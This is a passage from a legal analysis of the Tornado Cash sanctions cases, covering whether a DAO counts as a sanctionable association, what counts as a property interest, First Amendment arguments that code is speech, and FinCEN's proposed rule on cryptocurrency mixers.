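OFAC lists a person, then blocks the property in which that person has an interest. Even if the pools had been property, the Treasury would still have needed a person or group called Tornado Cash to list, and a connection between it and the pools. The Fifth Circuit left open whether such a person or group existed, so its decision did not disturb the listing of Tornado Cash itself, as Latham & Watkins' *Fifth Circuit Overturns OFAC Sanctions Against Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2024), a law firm's reading of the case, noted. Mutable contracts may well be property, but in any future case OFAC can block them only if it can name a person or group with an interest in them.

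### A body of people with a common purpose

The two executive orders and the North Korea statute target "any person", which in OFAC's regulations includes any entity, such as a corporation, association or "other organization". A group does not have to be registered anywhere to qualify. If it did, OFAC could not sanction drug cartels or terrorist groups as entities.

In his *Order* (2023) for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, Pitman settled on the word "association". He took its ordinary meaning from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which refers to people who have "combined" for a common purpose or cause. He therefore required OFAC to show that Tornado Cash consisted of a body of individuals and that this body furthered a common purpose.

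Pitman concluded that the founders, the developers and the DAO were that body, because they had joined together to develop, promote and govern Tornado Cash. Semenov had said that the founders and developers mostly did research and published code. The DAO governed the platform, including "all deployments, protocol changes, and important decisions". Under this arrangement, they had advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay key contributors and decided how relayers would be paid.

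The evidence for Pitman's finding is stronger than the test he applied. The dictionary definition requires people to have *combined*, but his two-part version omits that word. Without it, the users of a pool might also count as an association, because they are a body of individuals who all want privacy and each deposit gives the others more of it. But they have not combined in any ordinary sense, because most have never communicated and none can direct the rest. People who hire staff and pay them from a common fund have combined, so Pitman's finding would hold under a stricter test, at least for the people who did those things.

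OFAC could also have relied on a looser word, "group". Lawfare, a website on national security law, includes that word when it quotes the definition of "entity", but Pitman's quotation does not.

### Autonomous software, silent token holders and unlisted founders

The six users objected that Tornado Cash was autonomous software and not an organisation. Pitman replied that OFAC had identified both a program called Tornado Cash and a set of people who ran and profited from a service of the same name. This is a fair answer, because people may have been running the website, the registry or the fund even though the pools run without anybody.

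The users' better objection was that holders of the TORN token had never agreed to pursue anything together. The DAO as OFAC described it includes anyone who owns TORN, even a person who bought some on an exchange as a gamble and has never looked at a proposal. According to *No Place to Hide*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, OFAC answered that an association does not need mutual agreement, only an organised body that furthers a common purpose.

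Pitman sided with OFAC. He wrote that the users had taken their requirement of an agreement from unrelated areas of law, such as racketeering and contract. He called the DAO "an entity unto itself", which had shown a common purpose through the members who voted. He compared the other members to shareholders who never vote at company meetings, which does not stop the company from existing.

The comparison is limited because a company exists once a government registers it, even if every shareholder ignores it, while an unregistered association exists only because certain people act together. The active holders of TORN can therefore form an association even if other holders stay silent, but the silent holders don't obviously belong to it. Blockchain Association (2023), an industry group that filed a brief in the Florida appeal, went further and argued that no evidence from the time tied the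 founders, developers and DAO into one organisation. The job advertisements and the pay fund are hard to reconcile with that claim.

The users also asked how an association could remain when OFAC had expressly left everyone in it off the list. Pitman replied that OFAC often lists a company without listing its owners or officers, and that the company still exists.

IEEPA requires a *foreign* country or national to have an interest in the property, and the users had argued that Tornado Cash was neither. Pitman explained at length why it was an entity but not what made it foreign, a gap in his reasoning that has attracted less attention. Two of its three founders were Russian, the third lived in the United States, and its token holders could be anywhere.

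### What counts as an interest

An interest in property can be much weaker than ownership. A bank with a mortgage on a house has an interest in the house, although somebody else owns it. OFAC's regulations cover an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". The users wanted Pitman to use the definition in *Black's Law Dictionary*, which requires a legal or equitable claim to the property.

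Pitman refused, relying on earlier cases. In 1984, the Supreme Court had read "any interest" to include interests that nobody could enforce in court. In the 2003 case *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft*, the court found that Hamas had a beneficial interest in a charity's property because Hamas stood to receive the proceeds.

Pitman then found a similar interest in the relayer fees. The DAO received a "regular stream of revenue" whenever a user withdrew through a relayer, as the great majority did, and Tornado Cash had designed the payment structure for that purpose. The users cited a 1992 case in which the government argued that Iraq had an interest in money it had already paid to an American supplier because the supplier had broken the contract. The court rejected that argument. Pitman thought the DAO's interest was much more direct, since the DAO was collecting its fees, while Iraq had not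 even alleged a breach.

The users compared the DAO to a power company, which sells more electricity in hot weather but has no property interest in the weather. Pitman answered that the company has an interest in its equipment and transmission rights. That is true, but the equipment corresponds to the relayer registry, which the DAO controlled. The pools are closer to the weather, because the DAO could earn money from most of the people who use them without having a property interest in the pools themselves.

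### Who received the relayer fees

Willett read the same record and found no sign that the designated entity received fees from any contract, mutable or immutable. In his example, a user making a withdrawal pays 1 ETH for gas, 1 ETH to the relayer and 1 ETH to the relayer registry. The registry's share goes to people who have locked their TORN. Pitman described that share as revenue of the DAO, while Willett treated it as income of the individual holders, none of whom the government had shown to be foreign.

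Pitman's reading of who got the money is the more natural one. The people who collect the fees are the same people who can vote in the DAO. If the DAO is an association of those people, it makes little sense to say that they profit and the association doesn't. Similarly, a law firm organised as a partnership still has an interest in its fees when it pays them straight to the partners.

Willett has the stronger argument about where the money comes from. The registry charges the fee and the pools charge nothing, so the fees establish an interest in the registry. Pitman needed *Holy Land* to extend that interest to the pools, but the case does not quite support this step, because the charity there held money it had raised for Hamas, while the pools hold nothing for the DAO.

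The government's proof was also incomplete. The blockchain publicly records which addresses have locked TORN, but not their owners' nationalities, so OFAC would have had to connect at least one of those addresses to a foreign owner.

### Judge Wetherell's broader theory

Judge T. Kent Wetherell II, of the federal court for northern Florida, avoided that problem when he ruled for the Treasury in *Coin Center v. Yellen* on 30 October 2023. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal* show that he used the same description of the entity as Pitman, and CryptoSlate reported that he held Tornado Cash to be an "association". But the challengers had focused on the core contracts that nobody could change, and his main reasoning concerned interest.

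Wetherell reasoned that more users make the pools larger, larger pools hide users better, and a more effective mixer makes TORN more valuable. Everyone who holds TORN therefore has an "indirect beneficial 'interest'" in the pools, in his view, even without the relayer fees. No BS Bitcoin's *Coin Center's Tornado Cash OFAC Sanctions Lawsuit Dismissed* quotes passages of the ruling in which he compares token holders to stockholders and notes that TORN already had substantial value before those fees began in March 2022. He used the same reasoning to reject Coin Center's claim that the developers had abandoned the pools, since they still gained from the pools' success after giving up control.

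Wetherell's theory is too broad. A sanctioned businessman who owns a café next to a football ground gains from every sold-out match, but that does not let OFAC block the ground. Blockchain Association distinguished between the intended beneficiaries of an arrangement and people who merely happen to benefit, and warned that on this view OFAC could sanction anything from which a listed person derives some advantage.

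The brief's second objection is narrower and harder to answer. Wetherell found that TORN holders had an interest in the property, but OFAC had listed only the collective, not its members. IEEPA is satisfied if any foreign national has an interest in the property, whereas the executive orders block the property of the person OFAC has listed. A Russian founder's stake in TORN might therefore satisfy IEEPA and still leave the pools outside the orders, unless the listed association has an interest of its own.

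Pitman's ruling was reversed and Wetherell's judgment was vacated, so neither now binds anyone. The government and Coin Center both asked the Eleventh Circuit to end the Florida case, but they disagreed about why it was over. The Block's *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions to come to* (2025) quotes their joint motion, in which the government said the delisting had made the appeal moot, while Coin Center said the appeal would become moot only once the Texas judgment was final and unappealable.

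### Taking the people away one at a time

Suppose the people behind a program like Tornado Cash leave it gradually. At the start, developers write proposals, token holders vote on them and a fund pays for the work. At this stage, Pitman's test is easy to meet and the group can respond to a sanction. Tornado Cash's DAO, for example, could have changed its website or removed pools from its registry, which would have made the mixer less convenient for everyone. This counts against Blockchain Association's argument that listing Tornado Cash was pointless because sanctions aim to change behaviour and nobody could change the pools.

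A DAO may carry on after its developers leave, and something close to this happened with Ooki DAO. The company bZeroX ran a trading service on Ethereum until August 2021, when its two founders transferred control to a DAO that later took the name Ooki. One of them had told the community that, after the transfer, the founders couldn't really do anything when regulators asked them to comply. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform. The CFTC defined the DAO as the token holders who had voted.

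A DAO has no office where anyone can deliver court papers, so the CFTC submitted them through the help chat on Ooki's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick in San Francisco accepted this method but also had the CFTC serve the two founders as token holders. He held that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association under California law. A group qualifies if its members share a common purpose and act under a common name in circumstances where fairness requires treating them as one body. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment that fined it $643,542 and ordered it to take down its website.

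Because Ooki never put up a defence, the judgment is weak evidence of how a court would decide a contested case. The DAO also still had the keys to its contracts, so it could obey an order to stop. The case does show that an organisation does not cease to exist just because its founders hand it to its customers.

The suit against Lido DAO, by contrast, was contested. Lido pools people's Ether to earn validators' rewards, and holders of its LDO token vote on how it works. Andrew Samuels, who had bought LDO on an exchange and lost money, sued the DAO and several investment firms that had backed it. The defence argued that Lido was not a legal entity. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria, also in San Francisco, allowed most of the case to proceed. He ruled that Lido could be a general partnership on the facts Samuels alleged. Under California law, a general partnership arises whenever people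 carry on a business for profit as co-owners, whether or not they mean to form one. Three of the investors could be partners, because Samuels alleged that they had taken a real part in running Lido. Chhabria dismissed the claim against a fourth, about which Samuels had alleged much less.

A partnership is also an "entity" under OFAC's rules, so this reasoning gives the government a second basis for sanctioning a DAO. The consequences for members are harsher than under Pitman's approach, because partners are usually liable for the partnership's debts. Chhabria was only deciding whether the claims could go forward, and he did not hold that everyone who owned a few tokens was a partner.

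If the members of a DAO are the people who vote, as the CFTC said of Ooki, a DAO in which nobody votes has no members. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner who dissented from the case, objected that this approach punishes people for taking part in governance. It also lets them avoid liability by not voting. If voting stopped at Tornado Cash, the registry would still pay fees to everyone with locked tokens, so these people would keep a financial interest in the mixer but would no longer be doing anything together. A court might say that they still form an association because they could vote later, but that stretches the word, since neighbouring homeowners don't have an association merely because they could form one.

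A single voter is not a "body" of individuals, but OFAC does not need a body to impose sanctions. The attacker who took over Tornado Cash's governance in May 2023 had sole power over the registry for a time. If OFAC had been able to identify him, it could have treated him as an individual with an interest in whatever he controlled.

In the final stage, the DAO can no longer act because the last voters have lost their keys or a bug prevents any proposal from passing. The pools keep running, but there is no association left to sanction. The registry used to be mutable, but nobody can change it now, so the argument in *Van Loon* applies to it too. OFAC could still put the name "Tornado Cash" on its list, but the name would refer to nobody, so there would be no property to block.

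### Companies with no members

A dead DAO is a program without a legal person. Some legal scholars have proposed the opposite, a legal person without any people. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described in 2014 how somebody might build one from an ordinary limited liability company (LLC), a type of American business whose owners are called members:

1. Anna sets up an LLC with herself as its only member.
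2. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
3. She transfers money and the program to the company.
4. She resigns, which leaves a company with no members, run by software.

The last step is the controversial one. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, such as 90 days. Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override such a rule in some states. As a fallback, he suggested having two companies own each other, so that neither lacks a member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in 2018 that legislatures plainly did not intend LLCs to outlive their last member and that courts would not read the statutes that way. Scherer's prediction seems safer, at least for cases where somebody deliberately left a company without members.

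Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies with no people in them would appeal to criminals, because punishment cannot deter such companies. He doubted that governments would prevent them, because states and countries compete for the business of registering companies and rarely ask who controls them.

A zero-member company would be easier to sanction, though, because it would be an "entity" on any reading of OFAC's regulations. It would have a name, a place of registration and its own property, and if it were a foreign company, nobody could dispute the foreign interest. OFAC could freeze its bank account without proving that anyone had agreed to anything. Mixer developers who wanted to stay beyond OFAC's reach would do better to leave their code without a legal entity, as the makers of Tornado Cash did with the pools. If a state dissolved the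 company, the legal person would cease to exist, but any immutable program would keep running.

### Listing individuals

Most of these difficulties disappear when OFAC lists an individual, because an individual is a "person" under the regulations and his bank accounts and cryptocurrency are property under any definition. On 23 August 2023, six days after Pitman's ruling, OFAC listed Roman Semenov, a Russian national, and prosecutors announced charges against him and Storm. Ballard Spahr's *Complex Civil and Criminal Cases Converge* (2023) traces these events from the civil case to the criminal one.

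The listing blocks Semenov's own assets, including any TORN he holds, and forbids Americans to deal with him. It does not forbid them to use the pools, because being listed does not give him an interest in them. But if Semenov has locked TORN in the governance contract, part of the fee on a relayed withdrawal could go to him, and an American who paid it might be dealing in a sanctioned person's property. Showing this would require the kind of evidence that Willett found missing in *Van Loon*, but about Semenov alone instead of a whole organisation.

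Semenov stayed on the sanctions list after Tornado Cash was removed. His listing did not depend on whether Tornado Cash was an association or whether anyone could own a pool.

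## Whether banning code restricts speech

Congress could remove the obstacles that OFAC met in *Van Loon* by amending IEEPA, for instance to let the President forbid dealings with a program that nobody owns. But a statute cannot override the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The six users in Texas argued that the Tornado Cash sanctions violated the amendment, relying on a line of cases that programmers usually sum up as "code is speech".

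The slogan "code is speech" treats four different acts as one. Suppose Anna writes a mixer. She publishes it by posting the source code, the version that people can read, on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. She then deploys it: her computer translates the source code into object code, the version that machines execute, and she sends this to Ethereum as a smart contract. Ben, a student, runs a copy on a test network with worthless tokens to see how the zero-knowledge proofs work. Carla uses the program to move money, sending 100 ETH to the pool that Anna deployed and withdrawing it to a new address.

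Almost all the leading cases are about publishing code. A ruling that a programmer may post code does not decide whether someone else may use it to send money.

### Encryption exports in the 1990s

American export rules used to treat strong encryption software as a kind of weapon, and anyone who wanted to send it abroad or post it online needed a licence. Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the rules in 1994 with *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that prints the source code of several encryption programs. The State Department told him that he could export the book freely but needed a licence for a floppy disk containing the same code.

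Karn sued, and in 1996 Judge Charles Richey of the federal trial court in Washington ruled against him. Richey assumed that the First Amendment protected the code on the disk but upheld the licence requirement under intermediate scrutiny, a test the Supreme Court had devised in 1968 in the case of David O'Brien, who had burned his draft card. The test applies to laws that restrict speech only as a side effect of regulating something else. Such a law survives if it furthers an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and does not restrict much more speech than it needs to. A law aimed at what people say usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Richey thought the government was worried about foreigners encrypting their messages, not about the ideas on the disk. The government then moved encryption exports to a different set of rules, and the appeals court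 sent the case back without reviewing his reasoning.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption program, won in the trial court and on appeal. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. In 1999 two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel reached the same result on narrower grounds. According to Krause (2026), whose appeals court opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* re-examines these cases, the panel relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to state hypotheses and check one another's work. It took no position on object code. It struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion to block publication in advance. The court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it, so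 *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

The Sixth Circuit went further in 2000. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share what they know with one another. They compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They did not ask how people used Junger's code in practice, and said a court should consider what the code could do only later, when applying intermediate scrutiny. They sent the case back to the trial court for that review without saying who should win.

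### Why *Corley* helped both sides

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court applied the test to a program that people were using to break the law. Eric Corley published a hacker magazine whose website posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids distributing such tools.

The Second Circuit held that DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs, was speech in both source code and object code because programmers can learn from either. It still upheld an order that barred Corley from posting the program or linking to it. The court reasoned that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act applied to DeCSS because of what the program could make a computer do, and that this "functional capability is not speech".

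Programmers and governments both now cite *Corley*, and both can do so fairly. The court treated code as speech, as programmers argue, but it also applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order that restricted publishing code, even though publishing is the act with the best claim to protection.

The court also distinguished between a programmer's possible audiences. As Krause summarizes it, instructions to a computer never count as speech, messages to a program's users sometimes do, and code that one programmer shows another presumptively does. The distinction came partly from an earlier Second Circuit case, *CFTC v. Vartuli*, about software that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers meant customers to follow the signals without using their own judgment, and the court denied the software protection when people used it that way.

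### The Third Circuit and the gun files

The most important recent ruling concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that distributes files for 3D-printing guns, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute "digital instructions" that may program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient is a licensed manufacturer. The company and a gun rights group argued that all computer code is speech.

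A unanimous panel of the Third Circuit rejected that argument on 12 February 2026. Judge Cheryl Krause distinguished speech that the First Amendment *covers*, which the government must justify restricting, from speech that it *protects*, for which the government's justification fails. *Junger* had treated all source code as covered, but Krause held that purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, is not.

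She told courts to decide which code is covered by looking at five things: its technical form, such as source or object code; how people use it; who is communicating with whom; what it is for; and what, if anything, it communicates. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a commentary in a Richmond law journal, calls this "a new test and a new obstacle".

Krause did not decide whether gun files are speech. She upheld the dismissal because the company's complaint gave too little detail. The company had listed file formats without explaining which of them the statute covered, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge had offered it a chance to add this information, but it declined.

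Her main reason for rejecting *Junger* was that protecting all code would produce absurd results, such as a constitutional objection to laws against spreading ransomware. She borrowed two examples from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Robbing a bank can teach somebody how to rob one, and kicking a person in the shins communicates the idea of doing so, but neither act is speech.

These are good arguments against treating the *running* of code as speech, but weaker ones against treating its publication as speech, because a book about how to rob a bank is speech even though a robbery is not. Krause also compared code to navigational charts, citing a 1991 case about a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers had poisoned themselves. The court distinguished the encyclopedia, which it considered pure expression, from aeronautical charts, which it likened to a compass. But the court discussed charts in the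 context of liability for defective products, which is little help in deciding whether a state may forbid anyone to publish one.

The company's lawyers have asked the Supreme Court to reverse her ruling. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) argue that she considered function at the wrong stage. They point out that courts treat threats and incitement as speech, even though both cause real harm, and then ask when the government may punish them. They argue that courts should treat code the same way.

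The approach in *Junger* is better. A law against distributing ransomware would easily survive intermediate scrutiny, so Krause did not need to deny code First Amendment coverage to avoid the result she feared. The main practical difference is who has to produce evidence. Under *Junger*, the government must justify its ban from the start, whereas under Krause's test the publisher must first prove that the code is expressive.

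Blackman and Flores overstate how well this case would let the Supreme Court settle the matter. They call it "an unusually clean vehicle", but the complaint does not describe what is in the files, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether the files are speech. Blackman and Flores are right that the courts disagree. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington described the circuits as unanimous that writing and sharing code is protected speech. The government had conceded that point, and the court still declined to block the copyright law at issue. Two weeks after Krause's ruling, a federal trial court in Florida adopted her five factors.

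New Jersey initially chose not to respond to the petition. Edwards (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the Supreme Court then told the state to respond by 26 October 2026. A single justice can prompt such a request, so the request is weak evidence that the Court will take the case.

### OFAC's guidance on the source code

GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code soon after OFAC listed the mixer in August 2022. OFAC had not ordered the removal, but the penalties for breaking sanctions are severe enough to make companies cautious. A person who wilfully breaks sanctions faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and civil penalties can apply even to people who didn't know they were breaking the law.

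On 13 September 2022 OFAC published guidance that distinguished Tornado Cash's code from its service. Americans could copy the source code, put it online, discuss it, teach it and print it in textbooks. They could also visit the Tornado Cash website, but they could not carry out a "prohibited transaction" with Tornado Cash.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had represented Bernstein in the 1990s, thought this inadequate. EFF's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2023), filed in support of the Texas users, points out that OFAC allowed these activities only "absent additional facts" and did not say what those facts might be. OFAC also did not say whether a programmer could improve the code or use parts of it in another mixer. GitHub eventually restored the code as a read-only archive, but even the most active copy of the project had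 received fewer than ten updates since the listing.

The objection about improving the code is the strongest, because OFAC's examples all involve reading or repeating what somebody else has written. OFAC did not address improvements, which would have taken only one more sentence. A programmer who fixed a bug for the Tornado Cash DAO might be providing a service to a sanctioned entity. If she posted the same fix on her own page, addressed to nobody in particular, she would look much more like a publisher.

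EFF's client Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, teaches students about mixers. EFF conceded that the guidance made legal action against him "very unlikely."

### How the speech argument fared in Texas and Florida

The Texas users made two free speech arguments, and Judge Pitman of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas rejected both in about two pages. They first argued that the sanctions stopped them from donating privately to political causes. Pitman agreed that the First Amendment protects donations but held that it does not protect a right to make them "through any particular bank or service". Tyler Almeida, the plaintiff who had supported Ukraine, had not said that he had stopped donating or could not donate another way.

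The users replied that the government may not justify restricting speech by pointing to other places where people can speak. Pitman answered that this principle applies mainly to public spaces like streets, and that Tornado Cash is not one.

The plaintiffs also argued that the sanctions discouraged people from publishing source code. Pitman held that OFAC had blocked only transactions. Developers could still analyse the code and teach with it, but they could not "execute it and use it to conduct cryptocurrency transactions". He added that none of the six plaintiffs had said they held back from using the open-source code. This was a serious gap in their case, because the people EFF had described whose work had suffered, including Green, were not plaintiffs.

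The users did not appeal this part of the ruling, so the Fifth Circuit did not consider whether the sanctions violated the First Amendment. It decided *Van Loon* on the meaning of "property", which is the focus of a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2024).

In Florida, Coin Center and the other plaintiffs relied on freedom of association, the right to join and support groups without government interference. They cited cases in which the Supreme Court stopped states from forcing organisations to reveal their members or donors. In the extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy, Judge Wetherell replied that OFAC had not forced anyone to reveal anything. He found no legal authority for a right to donate with a preferred tool, and noted that one plaintiff had described Tornado Cash as part of his "regular rotation of privacy tools".

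Wetherell's distinction is legally sound, but it understates the donor's problem. On a public blockchain, the payment itself may reveal the donor, so the government can expose her without demanding a list of names. If all effective means of private payment were illegal, the disclosure cases would be much harder to set aside. In 2023, however, some were still legal, and the plaintiffs' own evidence suggested that they had alternatives.

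### Judge Failla's ruling in *United States v. Storm*

Roman Storm, the Tornado Cash developer whom prosecutors charged in 2023, asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that writing and publishing code is speech. Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the federal court in Manhattan refused in September 2024. She followed *Corley*, which binds trial courts in New York. She said that "the functional capability of code is not speech", and that using code to launder money and evade sanctions was far from the kind of coding the First Amendment protects (quoted in CoinDesk, 2024).

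She also held that the charges would survive intermediate scrutiny. The government had a substantial interest in preventing money laundering, unregistered money transmission and sanctions evasion, and that interest was unrelated to suppressing expression. Before Storm's trial in 2025, she ruled that he could not argue to the jury that the First Amendment protected his work.

Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* argues that the judge relied on outdated law. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data about which drugs doctors prescribed, writing that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". On Coin Center's reading, if prescription records are speech, then so is software, and judges should no longer separate functional code from expressive code.

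That reading of *Sorrell* is too broad. As Krause points out, the justices did not finally decide whether the records were speech. They struck down the law because Vermont had singled out drug companies' marketing to suppress a message it disliked. Neither court overruled *Corley*, as Coin Center admits. *Sorrell* does help people who publish code, though not those who use it to transfer money, by making it harder to argue that technical information falls outside the First Amendment merely because it is dry.

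A more promising criticism of Failla's ruling is that the prosecution combined acts that the First Amendment protects to different degrees. Storm had published code, deployed contracts, maintained a website and, according to prosecutors, run a business. Convicting him for running a business would not punish speech, but convicting him merely for posting source code might.

### Intermediate scrutiny applied to a mixer

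If Congress banned Americans from depositing money in the Tornado Cash pools or withdrawing it, but left the source code alone, a court would first ask whether the law restricted speech at all. Judges Pitman and Wetherell thought the sanctions on Tornado Cash did not restrict speech, and *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) supports their view. There, New York officials closed an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the closure raised no First Amendment issue because the officials were responding to the prostitution, which was not expressive.

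If the court resolved any doubt in the users' favor, it would next decide how strictly to examine the law. EFF argued for strict scrutiny because OFAC had singled out Tornado Cash for its "subject matter and function", financial privacy. But a program's function is different from any message in its code. The law would apply equally to a mixer whose code comments condemned money laundering, but not to an essay praising financial privacy. Intermediate scrutiny is therefore the more likely standard. The Supreme Court applied it in 2025 even to the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned.

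The government would easily show that it had an important interest unrelated to expression. North Korea had sent more than $455 million of stolen cryptocurrency through the mixer, and EFF itself accepted that preventing such laundering was a substantial interest.

The government would have more trouble showing that the law furthered this interest. The Supreme Court requires evidence that a law will reduce the harm directly and materially. A ban cannot close an immutable pool, and North Korean hackers do not obey American law. The government would have to argue that the ban drives away law-abiding users, leaving the hackers fewer people to hide among. The fall in deposits after the 2022 listing supports this argument. A court would probably accept it, because judges tend to defer to the government's predictions about national security.

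Finally, the court would ask whether the law burdened substantially more speech than necessary. EFF quoted an older and stricter-sounding version of this test, that the restriction be "no greater than is essential", but since 1989 the Supreme Court has not required the government to choose the least restrictive option. The law would inconvenience private donors, who would have to use another method. Everyone else would lose financial privacy, which matters but is not speech, so the ban would probably survive.

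A law against *publishing* the source code would be much harder to defend. It would affect teachers, security researchers and programmers who want to use parts of the code for something else. It would also achieve less, because the pools run from the copy on Ethereum and keep working even if the code is deleted from GitHub. Each copy of DeCSS gave its recipient a working tool for unlocking DVDs, but a mixer's source code is much less useful to a criminal because a new pool has no other users to hide among. To justify the law, the government would need evidence that publication was leading to new mixers that criminals used.

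### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA has its own protection for the exchange of ideas, which doesn't depend on whether code counts as speech. Congress added it in 1988 and widened it in 1994. The President may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "any information or informational materials", whatever their format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds, but it does not mention software.

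OFAC's regulations narrow the exemption by excluding software that falls under the export control rules and material that was not "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction.

The leading case on software is *United States v. Amirnazmi* (Scirica, 2011). Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer, sold Iranian customers ChemPlan, a program that provided prices and scientific information for planning chemical plants. The jury found that ChemPlan was not fully created when he sold it, according to Quimbee's *U.S. v. Amirnazmi*. The Third Circuit upheld his conviction. According to the blog post *Court upholds Iranian trade sanctions* (2011), the judges emphasised that the program was "dynamic", because it projected demand from variables the user chose.

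The rule about finished works gives OFAC little reason to deny the exemption to immutable software. Nobody can add to the code of a Tornado Cash pool, so that code is already "fully created". If OFAC tried to ban Americans from sending the source code abroad, the exemption would be a strong defence. The exclusion for export-controlled software might not help OFAC either, since the export rules generally don't cover software that is already public.

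*Amirnazmi* may also carry less weight now. The judges accepted OFAC's rule as a "permissible" reading of the statute under the *Chevron* approach, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. Courts outside the Third Circuit must now interpret the exemption for themselves. The decision still stands within the Third Circuit because the Supreme Court said that overruling *Chevron* did not undo earlier rulings that relied on it.

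In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania used the exemption for informational materials to stop the first Trump administration from banning TikTok downloads under IEEPA. They reasoned that TikTok carries videos and other informational materials, so banning the app would indirectly ban those too. The judges were protecting what people sent through the software, not its ability to perform a function. Their reasoning does not extend to a mixer, because a mixer carries money.

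Storm also invoked the exemption. Coin Center reports that Failla followed OFAC's narrower definition, and objects that she was inconsistent because she relied on the statute rather than the regulations when interpreting money transmission law. She should have started with the statute both times. But Storm would still have had to show that running a mixing service amounts to exporting information, which is hard to argue under any definition. No court appears to have held that the exemption protects software because of what it does.

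### Which of the four acts a government may restrict

Anna has a strong right to publish her source code. In the Sixth Circuit, the First Amendment covers it under *Junger*. In the Third Circuit, she would have to show that people use it to communicate, which she could do by pointing to the researchers who study it and the programmers who check it for errors. A court will still sometimes uphold a ban on publication when each copy is a ready-made tool for breaking the law, as in *Corley*. A rule requiring her to get a licence before publishing would be more vulnerable to challenge than a penalty afterwards, for the reasons the judges gave in *Bernstein*.

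Deploying is the least settled of the four acts, because no appeals court has ruled on it separately. Anna can argue that deploying is also publishing, since anyone can read the code stored on a blockchain. But she sends Ethereum object code, which is mainly meant for a network of computers to execute. For comparison, New Jersey's gun law forbids anyone to distribute the files to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers, and separately forbids unlicensed people to print the gun. The challengers made a free speech argument against the ban on distributing files, but relied on the right to bear arms to challenge the ban on printing. Deploying a mixer is closer to printing the gun, because it creates a working device that strangers can use. A government could probably forbid it, provided that Anna remained free to post the same code where nobody could send it money.

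Ben's experiment is not itself speech, but research often depends on running code as well as reading it. A ban that covered test networks would therefore invite a First Amendment challenge and do little to prevent money laundering. OFAC never claimed to forbid such experiments.

The government has the most freedom to restrict Carla, who is moving money. The two trial courts that heard First Amendment challenges to the Tornado Cash sanctions held that people have no right to a particular payment tool. The First Amendment would still limit how Congress could write a ban. For example, a court would almost certainly strike down a law that forbade Americans to use mixers only when donating to Ukraine, because it would discriminate against a political cause.

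## Bans on using the software and on serving its users

A government that cannot change a program can still forbid people to use it. The US government, for example, can forbid Americans to send money to a pool, and it can forbid banks, exchanges, app stores and validators to help them. Such a ban applies to people, so in principle it works even if nobody owns the program. Its success depends on how many of the important users and service providers the government can reach.

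OFAC's listing of Tornado Cash was partly a ban on using the software, but it relied on a statute that covers only property. Some other American laws don't have that limit, and in others the limit is less obvious.

### Section 311 and the withdrawn rule on mixers

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets the Treasury declare that a foreign country, bank, type of account or class of transactions is of "primary money laundering concern". The Treasury can then impose up to five "special measures". Four require American financial institutions to keep records, file reports or find out who is behind certain accounts. The fifth restricts or bans correspondent accounts and similar arrangements, through which foreign banks use American banks to make dollar payments.

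The Treasury can label a class of transactions a money-laundering concern without showing that anyone owns anything, as long as the transactions have some connection with a place outside the United States. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, first used this power in October 2023. It proposed a rule that would label international cryptocurrency mixing as such a class, according to GRIP's *FinCEN targets international crypto mixers as money-laundering havens*. The proposal defined a mixer as "any person, group, service, code, tool, or function" that facilitates mixing, which would have included the immutable pools.

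The rule was fairly mild. Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and similar businesses would have had to report transactions they suspected of involving foreign mixing, along with the customer's name and the addresses used. Carla, who moved 100 ETH through a pool in the previous section's example, could have kept doing so. The exchange where she later sold her Ether would have had to report her, and some exchanges would probably have turned such customers away to avoid the paperwork.

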